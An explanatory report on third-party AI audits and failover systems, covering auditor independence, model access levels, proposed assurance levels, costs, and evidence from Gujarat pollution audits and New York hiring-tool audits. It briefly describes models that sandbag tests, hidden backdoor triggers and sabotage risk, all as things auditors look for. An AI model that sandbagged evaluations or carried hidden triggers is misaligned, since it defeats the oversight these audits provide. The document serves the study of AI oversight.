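# Third-party audits and failover systems for AI: when they are justified and when they can be deferred

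## The two controls and their lighter alternatives

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) use controls to make harmful failures less likely or to limit the damage they cause. Some controls are simple, such as asking a colleague to read what the system has written before it goes out. Third-party audits and failover systems demand much more. In a third-party audit, independent outsiders examine an AI system, and often the organisation behind it, against stated claims or standards. With failover, the organisation keeps a second system ready to take over when the first one fails.

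AI systems differ widely in what depends on them. A drafting assistant in a 20-person firm writes first versions of letters and proposals, which staff then edit. A hospital's patient-triage system ranks arriving patients by how urgently they need care. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, offers a model that millions of people use directly and other businesses build into their products.

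### Third-party audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. It ends in a judgement that other people can use about whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets the standard. If the supplier of the hospital's triage system claimed that it almost never ranks a heart attack as minor, an auditor would test that claim on patient records the supplier did not choose. The auditor might also check whether nurses can override the ranking, as hospital policy states, and whether they ever do.

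"Third-party" describes who conducts the audit. According to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), an organisation can audit its own system, hire a second party to audit it, or submit to an audit by a third party.

Audits are expensive because they need scarce people and privileged access. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that an auditor's staff will probably need to combine skills in machine learning and law with knowledge of governance and technical standards, and that British firms in the field struggle to find such people. Access is harder still. An outsider who can only question a public chatbot learns little about how the developer trained it or which test results the developer withheld. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see the inside of the model, the training process, the company's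 records of its safety decisions and its allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. Much of this is commercially secret, and some of it would help an attacker, so the company has to arrange secure ways to share it. Audits also take more work when their readers want more confidence in the results, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the higher levels, auditors check more of the company's claims themselves.

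People often use "audit" for three other things.

An evaluation is any measurement of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as the share of medical exam questions it answers correctly. Audits often include evaluations, but they also cover matters that cannot be measured by a test score, such as whether the company followed its own release policy. Official usage is looser. The Australian government's *Terms and definitions* also counts risk and impact assessments as evaluations, and NTIA counts audits as one kind of evaluation.

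Certification is narrower than an audit. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The certifier checks only a fixed list of requirements, while an auditor can also test claims that no standard covers yet.

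Internal audit is a permanent function inside the organisation. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that it reports directly to the board, so that the managers whose work it examines do not control its findings. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies routinely have one. By design, it has unrestricted access to internal information, which outsiders rarely get. However, internal auditors work for the company they examine. A company can contract out the whole function, which Gomez and colleagues think may raise fewer doubts about independence than keeping all or part of it in-house, but with a greater security risk to sensitive information.

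### Failover

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *failover* as the ability to switch automatically, usually without human intervention, to a redundant or standby system when the active one fails or terminates abnormally. A monitor checks the main system continually, for example by sending it a small request every few seconds. When the replies stop or errors pass a set limit, a router sends new requests to the standby. Engineers then repair the main system and move the work back.

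For an AI system, the standby might be a second copy of the same model in another data centre, a model from a different supplier, or a much simpler program that follows fixed rules. Software for switching between suppliers is now common. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) studies "gateways", programs that sit between an application and several model suppliers and can redirect requests when one supplier is down.

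Failover is expensive because the organisation has to build or rent a second system, supply it with current data and settings, and test that it can carry the load, even though it may do no useful work for most of its life. The expense depends on how quickly the standby must be able to start, from cold (slowest) through warm to hot (fastest).

Two other responses to a failure can look like failover. One is rollback, in which engineers return the same system to an earlier version. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an example in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On 25 August 2025 the company put a faulty setting on some of its servers, and the models there began occasionally inserting Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It reversed the change on 2 September. A standby with the same setting would have produced the same errors. Rollback needs only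 a saved copy of the old version, not a second system, but engineers have to know which change caused the failure.

The other is shutdown, which stops the system and leaves its work undone. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a page on the EU's AI Act, allows the makers of high-risk systems to achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75*, a fail-safe plan lets a system "safely interrupt its operation" when something abnormal happens, whereas a backup keeps the work going. Staff can write their own letters if the drafting assistant shuts down, but patients keep arriving even if the triage system stops. Engineers call a system "fail-operational" when they design it to keep working after a fault because stopping would itself do harm. An intermediate option is "fail soft",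 listed in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, in which the system drops its nonessential work and keeps the rest going.

### Stopping, and being wrong

AI systems fail in two broad ways. They can stop working, returning an error message or no answer, which everyone who depends on them soon notices. They can also keep responding on time and in the proper format, but with answers that are false or worse than they should be.

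Pandey and Singh call these failures loud and silent, and they found one of each while stress-testing a gateway. The loud one began when a model supplier briefly returned an error. All 100 test programs waited the same fixed interval and retried together, which used up the supplier's request limit every time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The silent one occurred when two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added its own turn and saved the result, so the second save erased what the first had added. The model then answered from an incomplete conversation. Every request still returned the standard success code, and no measure of speed, errors or server health changed. Pandey and Singh work for a vendor, and their catalogue has only five entries, so it is better evidence of how silent failures arise than of how often they do.

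*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides a longer record, following a single personal-assistant system that switched automatically between eight model providers. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic indicator showed it as healthy. These went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests, yet a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures. In one of them, an error page got into the material the model was meant to summarise, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Wu excluded obvious failures and could not count undiscovered ones, so the study does not show what share of all failures are silent.

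Large developers have the same trouble. In August 2025 a routing fault at Anthropic sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, while the service stayed up. Users had been complaining since early August, but the company's own tests did not detect the problems they described, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar failure from spring 2026, in which a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in the middle of a task. Human reviewers and several layers of automated tests missed it. Monitoring a single metric gives little protection. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of measurement while the variety of its outputs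 fell by a factor of 6.5.

A standby does not help with an undetected error, because something has to trigger the switch. The usual health check tests whether the system replies, not whether the reply is correct. If the triage system ranks chest pain in women too low but delivers its list on schedule, the monitor raises no alarm and the standby stays idle. Once a nurse notices the pattern, staff can switch to the standby by hand, which helps if the standby does not have the same flaw.

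Switching to a fallback can even hide a failure. In another of Wu's incidents, a component could not find a file it needed and fell back to a cruder mode, as its programmer intended. It ran that way for five days, and the only notice was a line in a log that nobody read.

Audits have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Outsiders who test the triage system on a fresh set of patient records may well find the error about chest pain, even if the hospital never thought to look for it. They cannot restore a failed system, but they can check beforehand that a backup exists and that someone has tested it. Audits are also periodic, so a yearly one would most likely have missed Anthropic's faulty setting, which lasted eight days. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want automated monitoring between the deeper audits.

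### The lighter controls

An organisation can do a good deal without outside auditors or a second system.

An organisation can start with an impact assessment, which is a written account of whom a system will affect and what could go wrong, made before the system goes into use. The version for outages is older than modern AI. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* calls it a business impact analysis and uses it to identify the systems an organisation's essential work depends on.

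Internal testing means running the system on cases where the right answer is known. It also includes red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. The UK government (2021), in a blog post on AI assurance, treats red-teaming and impact assessments as the developer's job, and says an outside body should then check them. Tests can only reveal problems in the cases they cover. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding assistant to keep its answers short after several weeks of tests had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

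Logging records the system's inputs, its outputs and which version was running. Monitoring means checking that record for problems. Most monitoring counts errors and delays, which is enough to catch an outage. But to catch wrong answers, someone has to sample the answers and compare them with good ones. After its 2025 failures, Anthropic committed to running such quality checks continuously on the live service.

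In a staged release, the developer gives a change to a small "canary" group first, then waits through a "soak period" before releasing it to everyone. Fewer people encounter any fault, and engineers have time to roll the change back. Anthropic was already using canary groups in August 2025, but the method still depends on somebody noticing the fault.

In human review, a person checks an AI system's output before anyone uses it. This catches only the mistakes the reviewer can recognise. A nurse with the patient in front of her can see that a ranking is absurd, but someone reading an invented news digest may have nothing to check it against.

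A written manual procedure tells staff how to do the work without the system. For triage, it might be a paper form and a rule about which nurse decides. NIST lists manual processing among the standard ways to restore a service, but considers it usually acceptable only for short disruptions.

| Control | When the system stops | When it keeps working and is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Restores nothing; can check in advance that a backup works | Can find errors and false claims that the organisation missed |
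| Failover | Keeps the service going | No effect until somebody detects the error |
| Impact assessment | Identifies in advance the work that would halt | Identifies in advance the people a wrong answer would harm |
| Internal testing | Finds some crashes before release | Finds the errors that the tests cover |
| Logging and monitoring | Raises the alarm quickly | Raises the alarm only if it checks the content of answers; logs help to trace who received bad ones |
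| Staged release | Limits how many people a bad update cuts off | Limits how many people receive wrong answers from a bad update |
| Human review | Little effect | Catches the mistakes a reviewer can recognise |
| Written manual procedure | Keeps essential work going for a short time | Lets staff switch the system off and carry on, once they know of the error |

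## What makes an audit independent, and how deep it can go

Outsiders can rely on an audit only if the auditor was free to report bad news and saw enough to find it.

### Who counts as independent

Frontier developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code defines an "independent external" evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also be free from the developer's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations, with contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. The definition sets no numerical limit on dependence, so whether a borderline evaluator qualifies depends on how strictly one reads it.

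The most obvious difficulty is that an auditor may be paid by the company it audits, an arrangement usually called "auditee pays". The Code's drafters can hardly have meant the strict reading, that any such fee disqualifies an auditor, because the Code leaves developers to appoint their own evaluators and to supply the time and computing power for the work. A more plausible reading is that the auditor must be able to afford to lose the client. In financial auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues, the usual benchmark is that no client should supply more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees.

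An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would struggle to stay within either limit. It would need seven clients of equal size to keep each one under 15%, and eleven to keep each one under 10%. But the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations it covers, according to their statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or audit firms that also do other work.

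A fee that stays the same whatever the auditor finds removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but the auditor may still want next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues cite the failures of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Insurers could pay the auditor instead, a regulator could pay from a common fund, or the whole industry could contribute through a levy. The paper doesn't yet recommend any of these because there is little evidence on them beyond a few experiments, including one on polluting firms in India.

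Other funders have interests too. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, founded AVERI, a nonprofit think tank that promotes frontier AI audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI risks, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. AVERI does not aim to become the industry's auditor, but Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for pilot audits. AVERI would probably pass the Code's test, since Fortune lists no developer as a funder. But readers of a pilot audit would want to know whether the audited company's staff had donated.

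An auditor that takes no money from a developer can also still need its goodwill. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research want to test models before release, and developers mostly decide whether to let them. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can pressure evaluators to soften their findings. On a natural reading of the Code, an organisation that cannot do its work without the developer's cooperation is operationally dependent on it, although that reading would disqualify much of the field. A legal duty to undergo audits would help, though a company under that duty can still drop a particular auditor. Illinois became the first US state to impose such a duty in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

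Government institutes avoid the funding problem. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, far more than the nonprofits have. But it still needs developers to give it access, and it answers to a government that may want its AI industry to grow or may be buying the same models. The Code's definition deals only with dependence on the developer, so it does not cover these interests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to recruit and keep experts, and partly so that no single institution controls AI oversight.

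A separate department of the same firm or a sister company clearly fails the Code's test. Engineers have sometimes used a looser standard. The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors* (2012), for example, describes a judgement separate from the people who design, develop or operate the system, which a department with its own managers might be able to provide. Brundage and colleagues argue that internal audit is not sufficient on its own.

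Whether an auditor is independent can also depend on the claim being tested. A hospital's quality department is independent of the company that supplies its triage system and could credibly test that company's accuracy figures, but it is not independent when checking whether the hospital's own nurses follow hospital policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models. Neither depends on the other for money or management, but as rivals, each has an obvious interest in how the other looks.

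Individual auditors can have conflicts of interest even when their employer has none. Many people with the right expertise have worked for a frontier developer and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclose it. Excluding everyone who holds shares might leave too few experts.

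The Code's definition has a gap that seems more serious than any of these. It protects the auditor's conclusions but does not specify who chooses what the auditor examines. A company could limit an audit to its safest product while leaving the auditor free to reach any conclusion about that product. The Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

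### How far inside the auditor can look

Evaluators describe their access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each kind usually includes.

With black-box access, the auditor sends the model questions and reads its answers. The developer can still give the auditor more than the public gets by switching off the safety filters, providing a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests, and showing the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The auditor can then estimate what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and can tell whether it is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

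Black-box testing can miss dangerous behavior because nobody can try every input. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who asks it 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing that answer. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

Grey-box access exposes some of the model's internals. The auditor may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word or piece of a word. The auditor can combine these to calculate the chance of a specific dangerous answer without waiting for the model to produce it. It can also include fine-tuning, in which the auditor trains the model further on chosen examples. This can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

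White-box access lets auditors examine and change a model's internal state as it runs. They can search for internal patterns associated with honesty or lying, or alter the internal state and observe how the model behaves. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that question-and-answer testing had missed.

People do not use these labels consistently. Charnock and colleagues count the model's written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box in their glossary. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could see, not just give the label.

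Auditing ordinary systems often requires less access. With only black-box access, an auditor could look for the error about chest pain by giving the hospital's triage system pairs of invented patients who differ only in sex and comparing their places in the queue. If the auditor could also see the risk scores behind the ranking, they could detect differences too small to change anyone's place. The training data might then help them find the cause. But to find out whether nurses ever override the ranking, the auditor needs hospital records and interviews, because access to the model would not show this.

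Deeper access carries a security risk. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and white-box access might let someone reconstruct part of the model. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers and having auditors run their tools there. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that hides each side's secrets from the other, although Brundage and colleagues note that these trials used only small systems not in commercial use.

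Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate from access to the model, and both can be scarce. At the lowest level of disclosure, the developer may give only yes-or-no statements about its own results. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. The European Commission's Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Even with deep access, evaluators who have three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

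A company may also refuse a request. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could improve its result by hiding its worst records.

### Right about the part, wrong about the company

Even a skilled and independent auditor with deep access can mislead people by examining too little. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part of a company, or a simplified version of it, and someone treats the result as a judgment of the whole company. They describe four ways this can happen.

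One problem is portfolio blindness, where an accurate audit of a developer's flagship chatbot misses a riskier model running elsewhere in the company. A frontier developer has many models at once, including unreleased ones, special versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

Configuration drift occurs when the system changes after the audit, or when the auditor tested a set-up other than the one in use. The model may stay the same while engineers change its instructions, loosen a filter or connect a new tool. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 was drift of this kind, because the company had not replaced the model.

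A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when a larger program breaks the task into innocent-looking steps, or when a user spreads those steps over several accounts. Conversely, a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls, so an auditor who tests the model alone may overestimate the risk.

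The last kind, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but its internal systems badly. If thieves copy the model from an internal server, they can run it without any of the public service's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should focus on the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They insist that abstraction errors are not rare, but they base this on how AI companies work, not on a count of audits that went wrong. The argument is persuasive for a company with dozens of models, but it matters much less for the 20-person firm with one drafting assistant, which has hardly any other systems for an auditor to overlook.

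Ordinary users do face one version of the problem. If the supplier of the hospital's triage system built it on a frontier developer's model, an audit of the supplier cannot give full assurance about the parts the supplier did not make. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

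The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues indicate how much an audit can rule out. The readiness forecasts are from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, to several versions of one system | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box, to one or more key systems | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
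| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box, to all models | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Full, with checks on the hardware | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own private tests on one system, makes a limited attempt to break that system's safeguards, reads the documents the company provides and interviews a few key people. This can reveal dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. It cannot reveal gaps between the paperwork and what staff do. It also cannot catch deliberate concealment, because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements. Some other industries would not consider work at this level an audit.

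At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described, and interview staff in several departments about how the company makes decisions in practice. They look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They also compare the model they tested with the one the public uses. An audit like this can expose sloppy work, or a company that published only its favourable results. It can still miss problems outside the sample, and a company determined to hide a model could probably do so.

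Brundage and his co-authors count METR's review of an Anthropic report among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, and METR examined its methods and evidence. In a related analysis, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Outsiders could not have judged this from the published text.

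It is unclear whether anyone has since completed an AAL-2 audit. Developers usually engage evaluators under confidential contracts, so one could have taken place without a public report. An evaluator could also have met that standard without using the label. The forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 depended on better ways to protect trade secrets and on agreed methods. Even if it was ready by then, companies may not have agreed to such an audit.

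At AAL-3, the auditors stay for years, may examine any system or decision, and review major choices as the company makes them. Someone other than the company pays them. They also track the company's computing power, because a large undisclosed training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at this level to catch most concealment, but not a sophisticated plot in which the company tampers with the monitoring equipment or several parties collude.

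AAL-4 audits, like arms control inspections, assume that the other side will cheat if it can. Several teams would work separately, make unannounced visits and offer rewards to whistleblowers, and some would take chips apart to look for tampering. The aim is to detect even fairly small hidden training runs, so that rival countries could rely on the results. Evading detection should require a method that nobody had thought of or an unknown flaw in well-studied encryption.

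At the top two levels, an auditor can check the records it receives, but proving that it has received all of them is much harder, and money alone may not solve that problem. For example, one employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible, and their dates for both assume that significant investment begins soon.

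### What an audit costs

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

AVERI's budget offers a rough check on these figures. Fortune reported that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year including overheads. At that rate, the AAL-1 estimate would pay for one person for 8 to 16 months, or a team of four for two to four months, which fits the work described. The $1 million for AAL-2 would pay for the same team for about six and a half months. That is reasonable as a minimum, but an audit that also needed specialists in security and biology would soon exceed it. The $5 million a year for the higher levels looks low, because it would pay for about 11 people, and AAL-3 requires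 a lead auditor, many subcontractors and continuous oversight of an entire company.

Besides paying the fee, the company needs its own staff to prepare documents, sit for interviews, set up secure access and help when the auditor's tests break. Charnock and colleagues point out that the people who know how to do this may have no time to spare, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate it, as companies in other industries do. Standard contract terms would save both sides some of the time they now spend negotiating.

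Delay can be a greater burden than either. Twenty business days is four working weeks, during which a developer may have to hold back a release. If engineers keep working on the model during that time, the version the auditor tested may differ from the one the public receives. These burdens are heaviest for small companies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a start-up unable to cope with even a low-level audit might decide not to launch its product. Automation could make audits cheaper, though auditors might spend the savings on more thorough tests.

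None of these prices applies to ordinary systems. Brundage and colleagues deliberately exclude companies that only use or build on other firms' models, and such companies can often buy a narrower assessment. A certifier issues a management-system certificate after checking that an organisation has the policies, responsibilities and records that a standard requires. A bias audit compares a system's results for different groups of people. An EU conformity assessment checks a high-risk system against the legal requirements before it goes on sale, and for many systems the maker can do this itself. A buyer comparing quotes has to check what each one covers, since a certificate for the hospital's management would not show whether the triage system ranks women correctly.

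Like a developer, a buyer faces hidden burdens of staff time and delay, and can estimate them in advance. If an audit of the triage system took 20 business days and occupied two hospital employees for half their time, it would use 20 working days of staff time on top of the fee. If the audit takes place before launch, the hospital has to wait for any benefit from the system. If the system is already running, the hospital doesn't have to wait, but patients bear the risk of any error until the auditor finds it.

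Sharing audits can reduce their cost. If a supplier sells the same triage system to 50 hospitals, it can pay for one audit and show the result to all of them. Each hospital would then need to check only what differs locally, such as its settings, its mix of patients and whether its nurses use the override.

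## What audits find, what they miss and when they change behaviour

An audit is worth paying for only if the auditor finds out something true that others did not know and someone acts on it. Few researchers have measured either. The strongest evidence comes from factories in India. The evidence on AI comes from a hiring law in New York, an older study of face-analysis software, and a few accounts, mostly by developers, of what outside testers found.

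### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures what leaves its chimneys and drains, and sends the readings to the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The written rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

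For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Before they began, regulators, auditors and factories all told them that the existing audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

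The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half the plants under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors, and the colleges rechecked a sample of those plants too near the end of the experiment.

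The rechecks showed that, under the old system, auditors hired by the plants had falsely reported about 29% of readings across all pollutants as compliant. For particulate matter (soot and dust) from boilers, these auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit. They put 73% of readings just inside it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that range.

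Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme. Some cheating continued, with auditors under the new rules still placing 39% of particulate readings just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

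Pollution also fell, though by less than you might expect from the drop in false reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for nearly all of the difference. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarged the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

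Duflo and colleagues trace this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When the regulator's inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor, and most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. Better incentives for auditors made their reports more accurate, but factories changed their behaviour only where an accurate report was likely to lead to a serious penalty.

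The researchers tested the new rules as a package and cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but no randomised group went without it that year. The parts probably also depend on one another. For example, if plants can choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will still win business, even with occasional rechecks.

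Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries, and the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. Particulate matter has a legal limit and an agreed unit, and any competent laboratory can repeat the measurement. Auditors of a frontier model often have to invent their tests, so two honest teams can disagree because they tested different things. Gujarat also had at least 34 audit firms to assign at random in each year of the study, while only a few organisations can test the most capable AI models in depth. Few regulators can threaten an AI company with a penalty as severe as losing its electricity.

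The lesson about incentives applies better to software, because software auditors have the same reasons to please a client. The same firms told the truth more often once the client could not choose or dismiss them and someone might repeat their work. Rechecking is also practical for many ordinary systems. The hospital learns within days which of its chest-pain patients had heart attacks, so a second team could rerun a sample of the auditor's cases through the triage system and compare the results with the actual diagnoses.

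### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and candidates for promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group. US employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

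*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a search for these audits a few months after the law took effect. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for information from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both.

Nobody can tell from the 5% rate how many employers are breaking the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it covers their tools. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence such as a recruiter's opinion. Two companies could buy identical software but describe their recruiters' habits differently, and only one of them would need an audit. When an outsider finds no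 audit, the employer may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law changed that employer's behaviour without making the software fairer.

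Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that employers did publish were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students started looking. Employers have an obvious motive to withhold bad results, because the researchers put the maximum fine for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case built on an employer's own published figures could cost much more. The data are much as one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, but they cannot prove it.

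More audits have appeared since. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find up to early November 2024, and reported extensive difficulty locating them. The city keeps no central register, so anyone comparing employers has to search their websites one by one.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the city department that enforces the law and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also found only one problem in 32 published audits, in which the Comptroller's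 staff found at least 17 potential ones. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

In Gujarat, by comparison, a plant's duty to submit an audit depended on what it made, where its wastewater went and how much of it there was. Roughly 30% of the plants in the experiment still submitted nothing in a given year, some because they disputed that the rules covered them. But outsiders could check the facts that decided who was covered, so the researchers could count the missing reports and the regulator could have pursued them. In New York, nobody knows how many audits there ought to be. Enforcement through complaints helps little because applicants who do not know that software has ranked them will not complain about it.

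When outsiders can't verify whether an employer is required to have an audit, audits will tend to come from employers with good results or cautious lawyers, and will reveal almost nothing about the others. Lawmakers could tie the requirement to facts an outsider can verify, such as whether the employer has bought a ranking tool and how many applicants it processes. They could also make employers that claim an exemption file their reasons, and publish every audit in one place. Until then, it will be hard to tell from a missing audit whether an employer has broken the law, or from a favourable one whether hiring software in general is fair.

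### Companies named in public

Auditors can sometimes change a company's behaviour without its cooperation. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They named the companies, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii, and showed that the programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to about 35%, than on lighter-skinned men.

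Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and the smaller Kairos, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were about 31% and 23%.

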